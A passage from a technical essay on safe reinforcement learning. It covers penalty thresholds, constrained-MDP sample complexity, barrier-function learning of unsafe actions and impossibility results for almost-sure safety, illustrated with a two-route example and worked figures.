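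Even so, learning a safe policy can be partly separated from learning an optimal one. Junges and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the transitions but not the costs of the actions. They first compute a set of permitted actions that meets the safety limit however the actions are combined, and the agent then learns the lowest-cost policy within that set. Since the set may leave out the best policy, they exclude the policy just found, compute another set and repeat. The agent explores safely throughout, but each new set requires another safety calculation, whereas an almost-sure constraint requires only one.

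Finding the most permissive set of actions is difficult. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) penalise a controller for each action it rules out, and look for the controller with the smallest total penalty that still guarantees a limit on a probability or an expected total. They prove this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. If the controller may also randomise over which actions it permits, there may be no best memoryless solution.

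### Penalties

A penalty for damage is the simplest way to turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one. Suppose that damage costs $c$. For an agent that starts at A, "left, then fast" is worth $9(1-p)-0.9pc$ and "right" is worth 4.5, so the penalty deters the agent if

$$c>\frac{5}{p}-10.$$

An agent already at B compares "fast" with "slow", a worse alternative, and needs a penalty above $8/p-10$. The table lists these thresholds alongside the two kinds of constraint.

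| Damage probability of "fast" | Share of "left, then fast" under a limit of 0.005 | Best value under that limit | Penalty needed from A | Penalty needed from B | Best almost surely safe value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | all | 8.991 | 4,990 | 7,990 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | half | 6.705 | 490 | 790 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | a quarter | 5.58 | 240 | 390 | 4.5 |

Only the last column stays the same. The required penalty grows as damage becomes rarer, because the agent expects to pay it less often.

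Some finite penalty is always enough in a finite MDP with discounting. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and any of them that is unsafe from a given state has a positive expected discounted damage there, so a large enough penalty makes it worse than the best safe policy. Massiani and colleagues give an explicit threshold for systems without randomness, on the assumption that an agent that has left the safe set fails within at most $T_f$ steps. In discrete time, their penalty must exceed

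$$c^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the largest reward outside the safe set. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the safe set, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. The bracket is an upper bound on what an agent could gain by failing, and the factor in front makes up for the discount on a penalty that arrives late. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a delay of 50 steps, that factor is about 194. Any penalty above the threshold gives a policy that is safe from every safe state and optimal among the safe policies, and in theory a larger one does no harm.

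The penalty threshold depends heavily on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the target orbit at rest, any positive penalty works. If the satellite instead earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, regardless of its speed, a penalty of 1 is too small, and they use 111. With no rewards, any positive penalty works, and the safe set consists of the states with value zero. The value function is then the same barrier function as before, with a finite number in place of minus infinity.

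An engineer doesn't need the exact rewards to choose a penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) charges a cost $C$ at every step after a failure, and proves that optimal policies are safe if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^{*}}}-r_{\max},$$

where $H^*$ bounds the number of steps to an unavoidable failure. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and ten steps, a cost of 1.9 per step is sufficient. This bound also assumes that each action has a single outcome. When chance plays a part, the engineer needs a lower bound on the positive probabilities as well, because for any fixed penalty there is some $p$ small enough to make "fast" worth the risk.

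### Letting the algorithm choose the penalty

Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, during learning. They raise it when expected damage exceeds the limit and lower it when expected damage is below the limit. Between adjustments, the agent solves an ordinary MDP with the current penalty.

With a limit of 0.005 in the two-route example, the correct penalty is exactly 490, which makes "left, then fast" and "right" both worth 4.5. Choosing between them with a fair coin is the best policy under the constraint, and it solves the penalised problem. But always going fast also solves the penalised problem, and it causes twice the permitted damage. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties alone are unsuitable when the limit is above zero.

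*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) avoids the problem by averaging policies. Its algorithm estimates the transitions from samples, solves a sequence of penalised problems, and returns a mixture of all the policies it found. In the two-route example, the multiplier would stay near 490 while the policy switched between the two routes, and the mixture would be close to the coin toss.

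If the limit is zero, the multiplier can only rise, because expected damage is never negative. Each adjustment is proportional to $p$, and the threshold is roughly proportional to $1/p$, so with a fixed step size the number of adjustments needed to deter "fast" grows roughly as $1/p^2$. The graph algorithm removes "fast" in its first round whatever the value of $p$.

### The sample cost of meeting a limit exactly

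Vaswani and colleagues also calculate how much data these problems require. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, and ask for a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the relaxed version of the problem, the policy may also exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples is then, apart from constants and logarithms,

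$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}},$$

which is the same as without any constraint. But when limits are small, $\varepsilon$ has to be small as well. With a limit of 0.005 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, a policy that always goes left and then fast would pass.

In the strict version, the policy must meet the limit exactly, and the number of samples becomes

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{5}\zeta^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

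The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest damage any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so in the worst case no algorithm can do much better. With $\zeta=0.005$ and a discount of 0.9, the strict bound is four million times the relaxed one. The factor $1/\zeta^2$ also appears in two later papers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds it for agents that learn by acting instead of querying a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds it for long-run average reward.

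The algorithm meets the limit exactly by aiming for a slightly stricter one, so that estimation errors do not push it over. This requires room below the limit, and an almost-sure constraint leaves none because no policy can cause less than zero damage. In that case $\zeta=0$ and the bound is infinite. The theorem covers only positive $\zeta$, so it does not show that almost-sure constraints are impossible to learn, but a guarantee for them has to rest on something else. Castellano and colleagues use the lower bound $\rho$ on the positive transition probabilities.

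### When some risk is acceptable

Requiring zero risk makes sense only if zero risk is achievable. Suppose every action in the two-route example, including "slow" and the one at C, had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing damage because any motor can fail. No state would be safe, and the barrier function would equal $-\infty$ everywhere, so it would no longer distinguish C from D, where damage is certain. Massiani and colleagues recommend limiting risk instead when randomness leaves no state from which an agent can guarantee safety.

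Even where zero risk is achievable, it may sacrifice too much reward. If an expected damage of 0.005 is acceptable, the joint solution earns 6.705 and the almost surely safe one earns 4.5. To get the extra 2.205, the agent has to consider rewards and risks together. Keeping the two problems separate by giving each state its own risk threshold would not achieve this. A threshold below 0.01 at B forbids "fast" and leaves the agent with 4.5. A threshold of 0.01 or more permits "fast" every time, and an agent that always goes left then exceeds the overall limit.

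*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers a joint method that also controls the risk during training. Each update moves the policy as closely as possible in the direction that improves reward fastest, while keeping it within or near the risk limit. If the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability any later violation stays below a bound made up of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update. This guarantee becomes less likely to hold as the number of updates grows. Policies trained this way in simulation controlled a humanoid robot and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions, with no further training on the hardware. However, the implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

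## Learning from experience which actions are unsafe

An agent that does not know which transitions are possible has to find the unsafe state-action pairs by trying them. Castellano and colleagues first study this problem without states, using a row of slot machines that may cause damage, and then apply the same rule to MDPs.

### Slot machines that cause damage

Suppose there are $K$ machines, and each pull of machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$. The player wants to keep only the safe machines, those with $\mu_a=0$, and drops each machine the first time it causes damage. A safe machine never causes damage, so the player never drops one. An unsafe machine will eventually cause damage, with probability one, if the player keeps pulling it.

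The first damage comes on pull $n$ if the machine survives $n-1$ pulls and then fails. The expected number of pulls up to and including the first damage is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}n\,\mu_a(1-\mu_a)^{n-1}=\frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

Exposure counts every pull of an unsafe machine, whether or not damage follows. Its expected total is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe machines, in whatever order the player pulls them. Three unsafe machines with different damage rates give these figures:

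| Damage probability | Expected pulls up to the first damage | Damaging events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 3 |

The player pulls unsafe machines 112 times on average but suffers damage only three times. Rarer damage increases the number of unsafe pulls but not the number of damaging ones. The number of unsafe pulls also varies widely, since the third machine has about a 5 per cent chance of going 300 pulls without causing damage.

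Castellano and colleagues contrast this bounded exposure with regret, the reward a player loses by not always pulling the best machine. In the usual reward problem, regret grows without limit. If two machines pay 4.5 and 4.6 on average, bad luck could always explain why one looks worse, so the player has to keep retrying that machine occasionally, forever, and loses a little on average each time if it really is worse. A single damage event, however, proves that a machine is unsafe, so the player never has to try it again.

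Finding all the unsafe machines takes longer than the exposure alone, because the player also spends pulls on safe ones. Put the three machines among seven safe ones, and let the player choose uniformly among those that remain. The search then takes about 818 pulls on average. To bound this time in general, suppose that $m$ unsafe machines remain among $k$, and that each causes damage with probability at least $\mu_{\text{low}}$. The next pull exposes one of them with probability at least $m\mu_{\text{low}}/k$, so the expected wait is at most $k/(m\mu_{\text{low}})$. For the ten machines, the three waits add up to at most

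$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(\frac{10}{3}+\frac{9}{2}+\frac{8}{1}\right)\approx 1{,}583.$$

The player doesn't have to choose uniformly. If each remaining machine gets at least a fraction $\lambda$ of an equal share of the pulls, the bound grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$.

### The barrier learner

In an MDP, an action can be unsafe because of damage that comes several steps later, so dropping an action at its first damage is not enough. Castellano and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that learns the barrier function $B^*$ from samples. As Vaswani and colleagues do, they let the learner query a simulator for any state and action, and each sample also includes the damage signal. The algorithm works as follows:

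1. Set $B(s,a)=0$ for every pair, so that every pair starts out as presumed safe.
2. Draw one pair $(s,a)$ at random, with equal probabilities, from those where $B(s,a)$ is still 0.
3. Sample a next state $s'$ and a damage signal $d$ for that pair.
4. Add two numbers to the pair's entry: $\log(1-d)$ and the largest entry of any action in $s'$. Then return to step 2.

Both numbers are 0 or $-\infty$. The logarithm is $-\infty$ if the sample caused damage, and the largest entry is $-\infty$ if the learner has already flagged every action in the next state. Either of these flags the pair, and since nothing the learner adds later can raise an entry of $-\infty$, the pair stays flagged.

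This is the Bellman equation for $B^*$ with a single sample in place of the average. Ordinary reward learning has to blend each new sample with earlier ones, because one sample gives little information about an average. Here, one outcome of $-\infty$ with positive probability makes the average $-\infty$, so a single sample of $-\infty$ is enough to determine the average.

The learner never flags a safe state-action pair. When it sets its first flag, no state has all its actions flagged, so the flag must come from actual damage, and the pair is unsafe. Every later flag comes either from actual damage or from an actual move to a state whose actions are all correctly flagged, so it is correct too. This argument relies on the damage signal being accurate.

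Until it has enough experience, the learner cannot avoid the opposite mistake of presuming that some unsafe state-action pairs are safe. Its table does not yet solve the barrier equation, and only a solution guarantees that the pairs labeled safe are safe.

In the two-route example, the learner flags D's only action the first time it samples it, and flags "fast" after 100 samples on average. It can't flag "shortcut" until it has flagged D, because before then it can't tell that a move to D is unsafe. On average, it samples "shortcut" once before flagging D and ten more times afterward. The expected exposure is 1 + 100 + 11 = 112, by coincidence the same as for the three slot machines. Only two of these samples cause damage, since "shortcut" leads to D without causing damage itself. The whole search takes about 516 samples, mostly of safe pairs.

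The learner stops sampling a state-action pair once it causes damage, so damaging events cannot outnumber unsafe pairs. This bound holds on every run, not just on average.

### How long detection takes

Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples $T$ that the learner needs to find every unsafe pair:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le (L+1)\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+1\big).$$

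Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is the minimum transition probability, and $L$ is the lag, which measures how many steps may pass before an unsafe choice leads to damage. Expected exposure has the same bound, because it cannot exceed the number of samples.

The proof sorts the unsafe states into layers. In layer 1, every action can cause damage immediately. In layer 2, every action can cause damage or lead to layer 1, and so on. The lag is the number of layers. (The published definition mentions immediate damage only for layer 1. It therefore misplaces a state where one action can cause damage and the other can lead to layer 1.)

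A slower version of the learner flags only pairs in layer 1 until it has flagged them all, then only pairs in layer 2, and so on. In the last of its $L+1$ stages, it flags the unsafe actions in safe states, such as "fast" at B. If both learners receive the same samples, the slower one never flags a pair before the original does, so an upper bound on the slower learner's time also applies to the original.

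Each stage is a slot-machine problem. Every unsafe pair in the current stage can cause damage or lead to a state whose actions already have flags, so each sample of it exposes it with probability at least $\rho$. If $m$ such pairs remain, the expected wait for the next flag is at most $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/(m\rho)$. Adding up the waits bounds the length of a stage by

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}\right).$$

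Multiplying by $L+1$ gives the theorem, apart from two details. The published proof replaces the sum in brackets with $\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+1)$, which is smaller than the sum if the logarithm is natural. For example, with one unsafe machine among two, the slot-machine version of the formula gives $1.69/\mu$, while the true average is $2/\mu$. Replacing the sum with $1+\log(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$ would be correct.

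The theorem applies $\rho$ only to moves between states, but the proof also needs every positive probability of damage to be at least $\rho$. Otherwise, a state-action pair that always leads to the same state could cause damage once in a million tries, and the bound would not reflect it.

For 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho=0.05$ and a lag of 5, the published formula gives about 288,000 samples, and the sum itself gives about 315,000. Both figures are bounds on the average number of samples. To find every unsafe pair with 95 per cent confidence, Castellano and colleagues multiply the bound by $1+\log(1/0.05)$, or about 4, which raises the published figure to 1.15 million.

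Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose. One reason is that the bounds count all 400 pairs at every stage. If each of the five unsafe layers has only two states, counting the pairs in each layer separately reduces the bound from 315,000 to about 160,000. In the two-route example, which has one unsafe layer, seven pairs and $\rho=0.01$, the bound with the full sum is about 3,600 samples, seven times the true average of 516.

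### Finding the support first

A learner can also estimate which transitions are possible, then compute the safe actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues sample every pair $N$ times and record which combinations of next state and damage signal occur. If the record contains every possible combination, it has the same support as the true MDP. The iteration for $B^*$ then gives the correct answer, even if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

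The only possible error is to miss a transition. A transition with probability at least $\rho$ stays unseen in $N$ samples with probability at most $(1-\rho)^N\le e^{-\rho N}$. Each pair has at most $2|\mathcal S|$ outcomes, one for each next state with and without damage, so there are at most $2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ transitions to find. The chance of missing at least one is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

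$$2|\mathcal S|^{2}|\mathcal A|\,e^{-\rho N}.$$

Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability $\delta$ gives the required number of samples for each pair:

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S|^{2}|\mathcal A|}{\delta}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same bound on the chance of missing a transition, for an agent that has to reach a target.

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, each state-action pair needs 286 samples, for a total of about 114,000. This calculation allows for 200 possible outcomes per pair, but a pair can have at most 20, because each possible outcome has probability at least 0.05 and the probabilities add up to 1. Using 20 instead of 200 reduces the total to 96,000.

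The figure of 114,000 holds with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, the barrier learner's figure is 1.15 million, ten times as many. Part of the difference arises because the barrier learner has no memory. If it sees "shortcut" lead to D before it has flagged D, it loses that information and has to see the move again. A learner that stores the transition can flag "shortcut" as soon as it flags D, so the second bound does not include this delay.

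The method's drawback is that it causes more damage. It samples every pair 286 times regardless of the results, so a pair with a damage probability of 0.5 causes about 143 damaging events, compared with one for the barrier learner. The extra damage hardly matters in a simulator, but it would on a real machine. A learner could combine the advantages of both methods by storing every transition and dropping a pair as soon as it can tell from the stored data that the pair is unsafe. It would then need at most 286 samples per pair, and each pair would cause damage at most once.

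### Learning without a simulator

Both bounds assume that the learner can start from any state, but a robot in a real room has to reach a state before it can try actions there. Suppose an unsafe state lies at the end of five moves, each of which succeeds with probability 0.05 whatever the robot does. The robot reaches that state once in 3.2 million runs on average, even though no single transition has a probability below 0.05.

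For expected-cost constraints, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that learning by acting is about as easy as learning with a simulator. One reason is that a state the agent almost never reaches barely affects an average. Under an almost-sure constraint, the agent can't neglect such a state.

The limit on damage does carry over to an agent that learns by acting. Suppose that each run starts in a state with at least one unflagged action, that the agent chooses unflagged actions where it can, and that damage ends the run. A run can then go wrong only if an unflagged action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is flagged. The learner flags a new pair in both cases, so the number of damaging runs cannot exceed the number of unsafe pairs. In the two-route example, an agent that starts at A has at most three damaging runs: one to discover "fast",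 one to discover D's action, and one that returns to D to discover "shortcut".

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier learner on a simulated robot that moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Hitting the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. The state is the robot's position and heading, and the action is a new target heading for the next half second. They divided each position coordinate into 21 values and the heading into 8, which gives 3,528 states and, with 8 actions, 28,224 state-action pairs.

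The learner ran for two million episodes. Each began in a random state and lasted until the robot hit something or had taken 100 steps. At every step the robot chose at random among the actions it still presumed safe. Castellano and colleagues show the unsafe regions the learner had identified for a robot heading left and one heading right, and how the number of detected unsafe states grew.

The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because the room is continuous and the learner sees only a grid. Each cell covers many positions, and an action may cause a crash from some but not others. One crash marks the action as unsafe for the whole cell, which may help explain why a robot that later used the barrier to reach a goal kept further from the obstacle than one that learned without it.

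The experiment also gives little support to the idea that safety takes less experience to learn. Castellano and colleagues compared robots that had practised the navigation task for 20,000 and 50,000 episodes, while training the barrier used two million. But the two differ in scope, because the barrier covers every state in the room and the task always starts from the same position.

### Whether safety is easier to learn than reward

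Castellano and colleagues compare the samples needed to find the safe actions with the samples needed to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Without constants and logarithms, the two totals are

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

They conclude that safe policies are easier to learn than optimal ones, because the learner only has to detect transitions, not estimate their probabilities. Halving the error in an estimated average takes four times as many samples. The reward learner also has to look further ahead as the discount $\gamma$ approaches 1, and small errors add up over those steps.

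But the safety bound depends on $\rho$ and the reward bound does not, so either can be the larger. They are equal when $\rho=(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2$. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, and the requirements per pair are as follows:

| $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Safe actions, $1/\rho$ | Near-optimal policy, $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
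| 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, learning which actions are safe takes a thousand times as many samples as learning from reward. A safety learner has to find even a transition that happens once in a million steps, while a reward learner can ignore it because it changes the value of a policy by less than 0.0001.

However, these formulas are upper bounds on how many samples particular methods need, and a better method might need fewer. Showing that one problem is harder than the other requires a lower bound for the harder problem and an upper bound for the easier one.

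Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, supply both bounds for reward. They study methods that decide in advance how often to sample each pair, and assume that the rewards are known. Estimating the transitions and solving the resulting MDP is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value with

$$\frac{1{,}369\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}\log\frac{16|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

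samples, apart from rounding. Their lower bound has the same form apart from constants, but the constants are far apart. After rescaling so that $\varepsilon$ means the same thing in both, the factor of 1,369 becomes about 1/70,000.

A lower bound for safety follows from comparing two MDPs that differ in one pair, which is harmless in the first and causes damage with probability $\rho$ in the second. In the second, $n$ tries pass without damage with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, and the learner's data then look exactly like data from the first. A learner that is right about the first MDP with probability $1-\delta$ therefore errs on the second with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\rho)^n$. To keep this at or below $\delta$, it needs

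$$n\ge\frac{\log\big((1-\delta)/\delta\big)}{-\log(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is 58 tries per pair. Any of the 400 pairs could be the harmful one, so a method that fixes its sample numbers in advance needs at least 23,200 samples in total. Estimating the support takes about 114,000 samples, which is within a factor of five of that minimum.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, use a similar argument for a different requirement, that a given policy reaches a target with probability one. A learner cannot certify this until it has seen the transition that leads to the target. In the simplest version of their example, if that transition has probability 0.01, certifying the policy with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 299 samples.

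With these bounds, each problem is provably harder in some cases. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, the figures are:

| $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Samples for the safe actions | Samples for a near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | at most 114,400 | at least 395,000 |
| 0.0000001 | 1 | at least 11.8 billion | at most 6.4 billion |

The first row supports Castellano and colleagues, and the second shows the reversal with all constants included. The support from the first row is qualified, because the lower bound for reward is a worst case over all MDPs of that size, and the theorem does not require the difficult ones to have transition probabilities of at least 0.05. At a more modest accuracy of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lower bound for reward is only about 3,900 samples, so the theory leaves open which problem is harder, although the formulas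 without constants strongly favour safety as the easier problem.

The advantage of detection over estimation also disappears when the constraint tolerates some risk. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study constraints that the agent may violate with a small permitted probability. To certify that a policy meets such a constraint, a learner has to estimate its probability of violation. If the comparison policy stays below the permitted probability by a margin $m$, the number of samples is, apart from constants and logarithms,

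$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)\,m^{2}}.$$

The first term is the number of samples needed to learn the rewards, and the second is the number needed to certify safety. With a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, the second term is 100,000 samples per pair, whereas detecting a transition of probability 0.01 takes on the order of 100 samples. Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid either term in the worst case. Their upper bound assumes a known limit on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the constrained problem once the data are collected.

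Once a learner knows the support, meaning which next states are possible, it may need no further samples to act safely. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers an adversary that can vary the transition probabilities within limits. In this setting, a learner that knows the support can satisfy the constraint on every trajectory with the same guarantee on its reward. Whether the method uses as few samples as possible is an open question.

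If transitions can be arbitrarily rare, learning to stay safe is harder than learning to maximise discounted reward. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study whether an algorithm's number of poor policies can be bounded in terms of only the size of the problem, the accuracy and the confidence level. Efficient algorithms with such a bound exist for discounted reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind exists for maximising the probability of staying safe forever, even when a small error in that probability is allowed.

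Suppose a robot has to stand forever on one of two ledges. One is sound, and the other gives way with probability one in ten million at each step. If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount of 0.9, choosing the weak ledge lowers its expected total by only about 0.000009 out of a possible 10. But its probability of staying safe forever is 1 on the sound ledge and 0 on the weak one. These safety probabilities are the same for any positive probability of collapse, but as that probability shrinks, the number of steps needed to detect the difference grows without limit. Akshay and colleagues find the same obstacle for certificates of reaching a target, and show that learning becomes possible when a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities is known.

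## What must be known in advance

Without a known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities, a learner can never tell whether it has found every unsafe action. With such a bound, it can stop at a chosen level of confidence that it has found them all. A learner that must not cause damage even during training needs more prior information, because the bound does not identify which actions are safe to try.

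### Knowing when to stop

Suppose an agent has tried "fast" at B $n$ times without damage. This record fits an environment where "fast" is harmless, but also one where it causes damage with a small probability $p$. For any $n$, the chance of a clean record, $(1-p)^n$, is close to 1 if $p$ is small enough, so no finite number of clean trials can show that an action is safe.

Clean trials can only rule out the higher damage rates. To rule out every rate of $p$ or more with confidence $1-\delta$, the learner needs $(1-p)^n\le\delta$, or

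$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a rate of 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 2,995 trials. Actions with lower damage rates will often pass the same test:

| Damage rate | Chance of 2,995 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 74% |
| 0.00001 | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 99.7% |

If the learner knows a lower bound $\rho$ on all positive transition probabilities, it can rule out positive damage rates below $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.001$, an action either never causes damage or does so at a rate of at least 0.001, so the learner can stop after 2,995 trials without damage and label the action safe. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) apply the same calculation to transitions in general in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*.

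The label is still not certain, because an unsafe action that causes damage at a rate of 0.001 passes the test one time in twenty. Raising the confidence to 99.9999 per cent takes 13,809 trials, less than five times as many, but no number of trials raises it to 100 per cent. The chance that an action that passes is safe also depends on how common unsafe actions are, so it may not be 95 per cent. If half of the actions tested are harmless and half cause damage at a rate of 0.001, about 5 per cent of those that pass are unsafe. If 99 in 100 cause damage at that rate and the rest are harmless, 83 per cent of those that pass are unsafe.

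If the assumed value of $\rho$ is wrong, the stated confidence is wrong too, and an engineer can't detect the error from clean data. An engineer who believes $\rho$ is 0.05 would stop after 59 clean trials, but "Fast", whose true rate is 0.01, has a 55 per cent chance of passing that test.

The barrier learner also needs the lag in advance. Its expected detection time is finite, but the data do not show when detection is complete. To stop with confidence $1-\delta$, it must run for a number of samples that depends on $\rho$ and the lag, and the lag depends on the unknown transitions. In one result, Castellano and colleagues replace the lag with the number of states, which is large enough whenever at least one state is safe. For the earlier example with 100 states and a lag of 5, this raises the requirement from 1.15 million samples to about 19 million. A learner that estimates the support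 does not need these extra samples, because its stopping rule does not involve the lag.

Ashok and colleagues consider it a relatively light assumption that the minimum probability is known. For example, chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and an engineer can read the minimum off a model written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, without constructing all its states. How to find the minimum for a worn motor or a wet floor is less clear.

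Instead of $\rho$, the engineer could know how many different outcomes each action has, counting damage as part of the outcome. The learner eventually sees them all and then knows the support with certainty, but it can't tell in advance how long this will take. "Fast" has two outcomes, and seeing the damaging one takes 100 trials on average if its probability is 0.01, but a million if its probability is one in a million. A learner that knows only $\rho$ can set the number of trials in advance, but it never becomes certain.

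### Why no learner can avoid the problem

Alur and colleagues show that when the transition probabilities of a finite MDP are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee, with high confidence, a limit on how many poor policies it will propose that holds whatever those probabilities are. This is true even though the learner knows the states, the actions, the starting state and which states are unsafe, and can simulate one step at a time and return to the start at any point. After each step, it proposes a policy meant to maximise the probability of staying safe forever.

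The proof resembles the earlier example of the two ledges. A robot starts on one ledge and may step across to another, where it must then stay. In the first environment only the first ledge is sound, and in the second only the second is. The unsound ledge gives way with a small probability at each step. Every policy is poor in at least one environment, because a policy that will probably stay on the first ledge forever is poor in the second environment, and any other policy is poor in the first.

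Now suppose an algorithm guarantees, with 90 per cent confidence, at most 1,000 poor proposals. Let it make 2,001 proposals, and let the unsound ledge give way with probability 0.00005 per step. In either environment, the chance that no ledge gives way during those steps is more than 90 per cent, and the data then look as if both ledges were sound. On such data, the algorithm must, with probability at least 0.8, make at most 1,000 proposals that are poor in the first environment. The same must hold for the second. But both can't happen in the same run, because each of the 2,001 proposals is poor in at least one environment. Two mutually exclusive events can't both have probability 0.8, so no such algorithm exists. For any other limit on poor proposals, a smaller probability of collapse gives the same contradiction.

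*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a broader result for linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid this" and "eventually reach that". The learner may sample any state-action pair, and its policy may use memory. With confidence $1-\delta$, the policy's probability of meeting the requirement must be within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible, and the number of samples must be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. The paper shows that this is possible in every finite MDP only if the requirement is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met it. The requirement "avoid damage forever" is therefore not finitary, though it would be if it covered only 100 steps.

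For requirements that are not finitary, they construct pairs of environments in which the learner needs at least

$$\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, where $p$ is the probability of the transition that tells the two apart. With $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 2,302 samples. This is fewer than 2,995 because a learner that has seen nothing useful can still guess the right environment half the time. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

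A fixed time limit makes approximate safety learnable, but not almost-sure safety. Over 100 steps, a transition with probability 0.0001 per step adds at most 0.01 to the chance of damage, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 can ignore it. The resulting policy may still cause damage in one run in a hundred. To guarantee no damage, even over a single step, the learner must distinguish a probability of zero from every positive probability, just as it must without a time limit.

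Neither theorem rules out learning that, like the barrier learner, eventually succeeds. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL requirements. Akshay and colleagues report that later work has obtained guarantees of this weaker, asymptotic kind.

Akshay and colleagues also show that checking an answer is no easier than finding one. If a verifier uses sampling to check a candidate proof that a policy reaches its target with probability one, the number of samples it needs again has no bound that depends only on the size of the problem and the confidence level. Likewise, no fixed number of trials without damage can confirm a list of supposedly safe actions, although a single damaging event can refute it.

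### What a lower bound makes possible

A known minimum probability removes the obstacle, but some methods still need an enormous number of samples. Ashok and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on a system with 12 states. Their own algorithm, which estimates the probability of reaching a target, often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It can be stopped at any time and still give a bound on its error. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be as large as 1, which makes the result uninformative.

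Akshay and colleagues use the bound to learn a proof that a policy reaches its target. The proof assigns each state a number that falls by at least a fixed amount, on average, with every step. If every state has a path to the target of at most $D$ steps, the number of samples is polynomial in the problem size and

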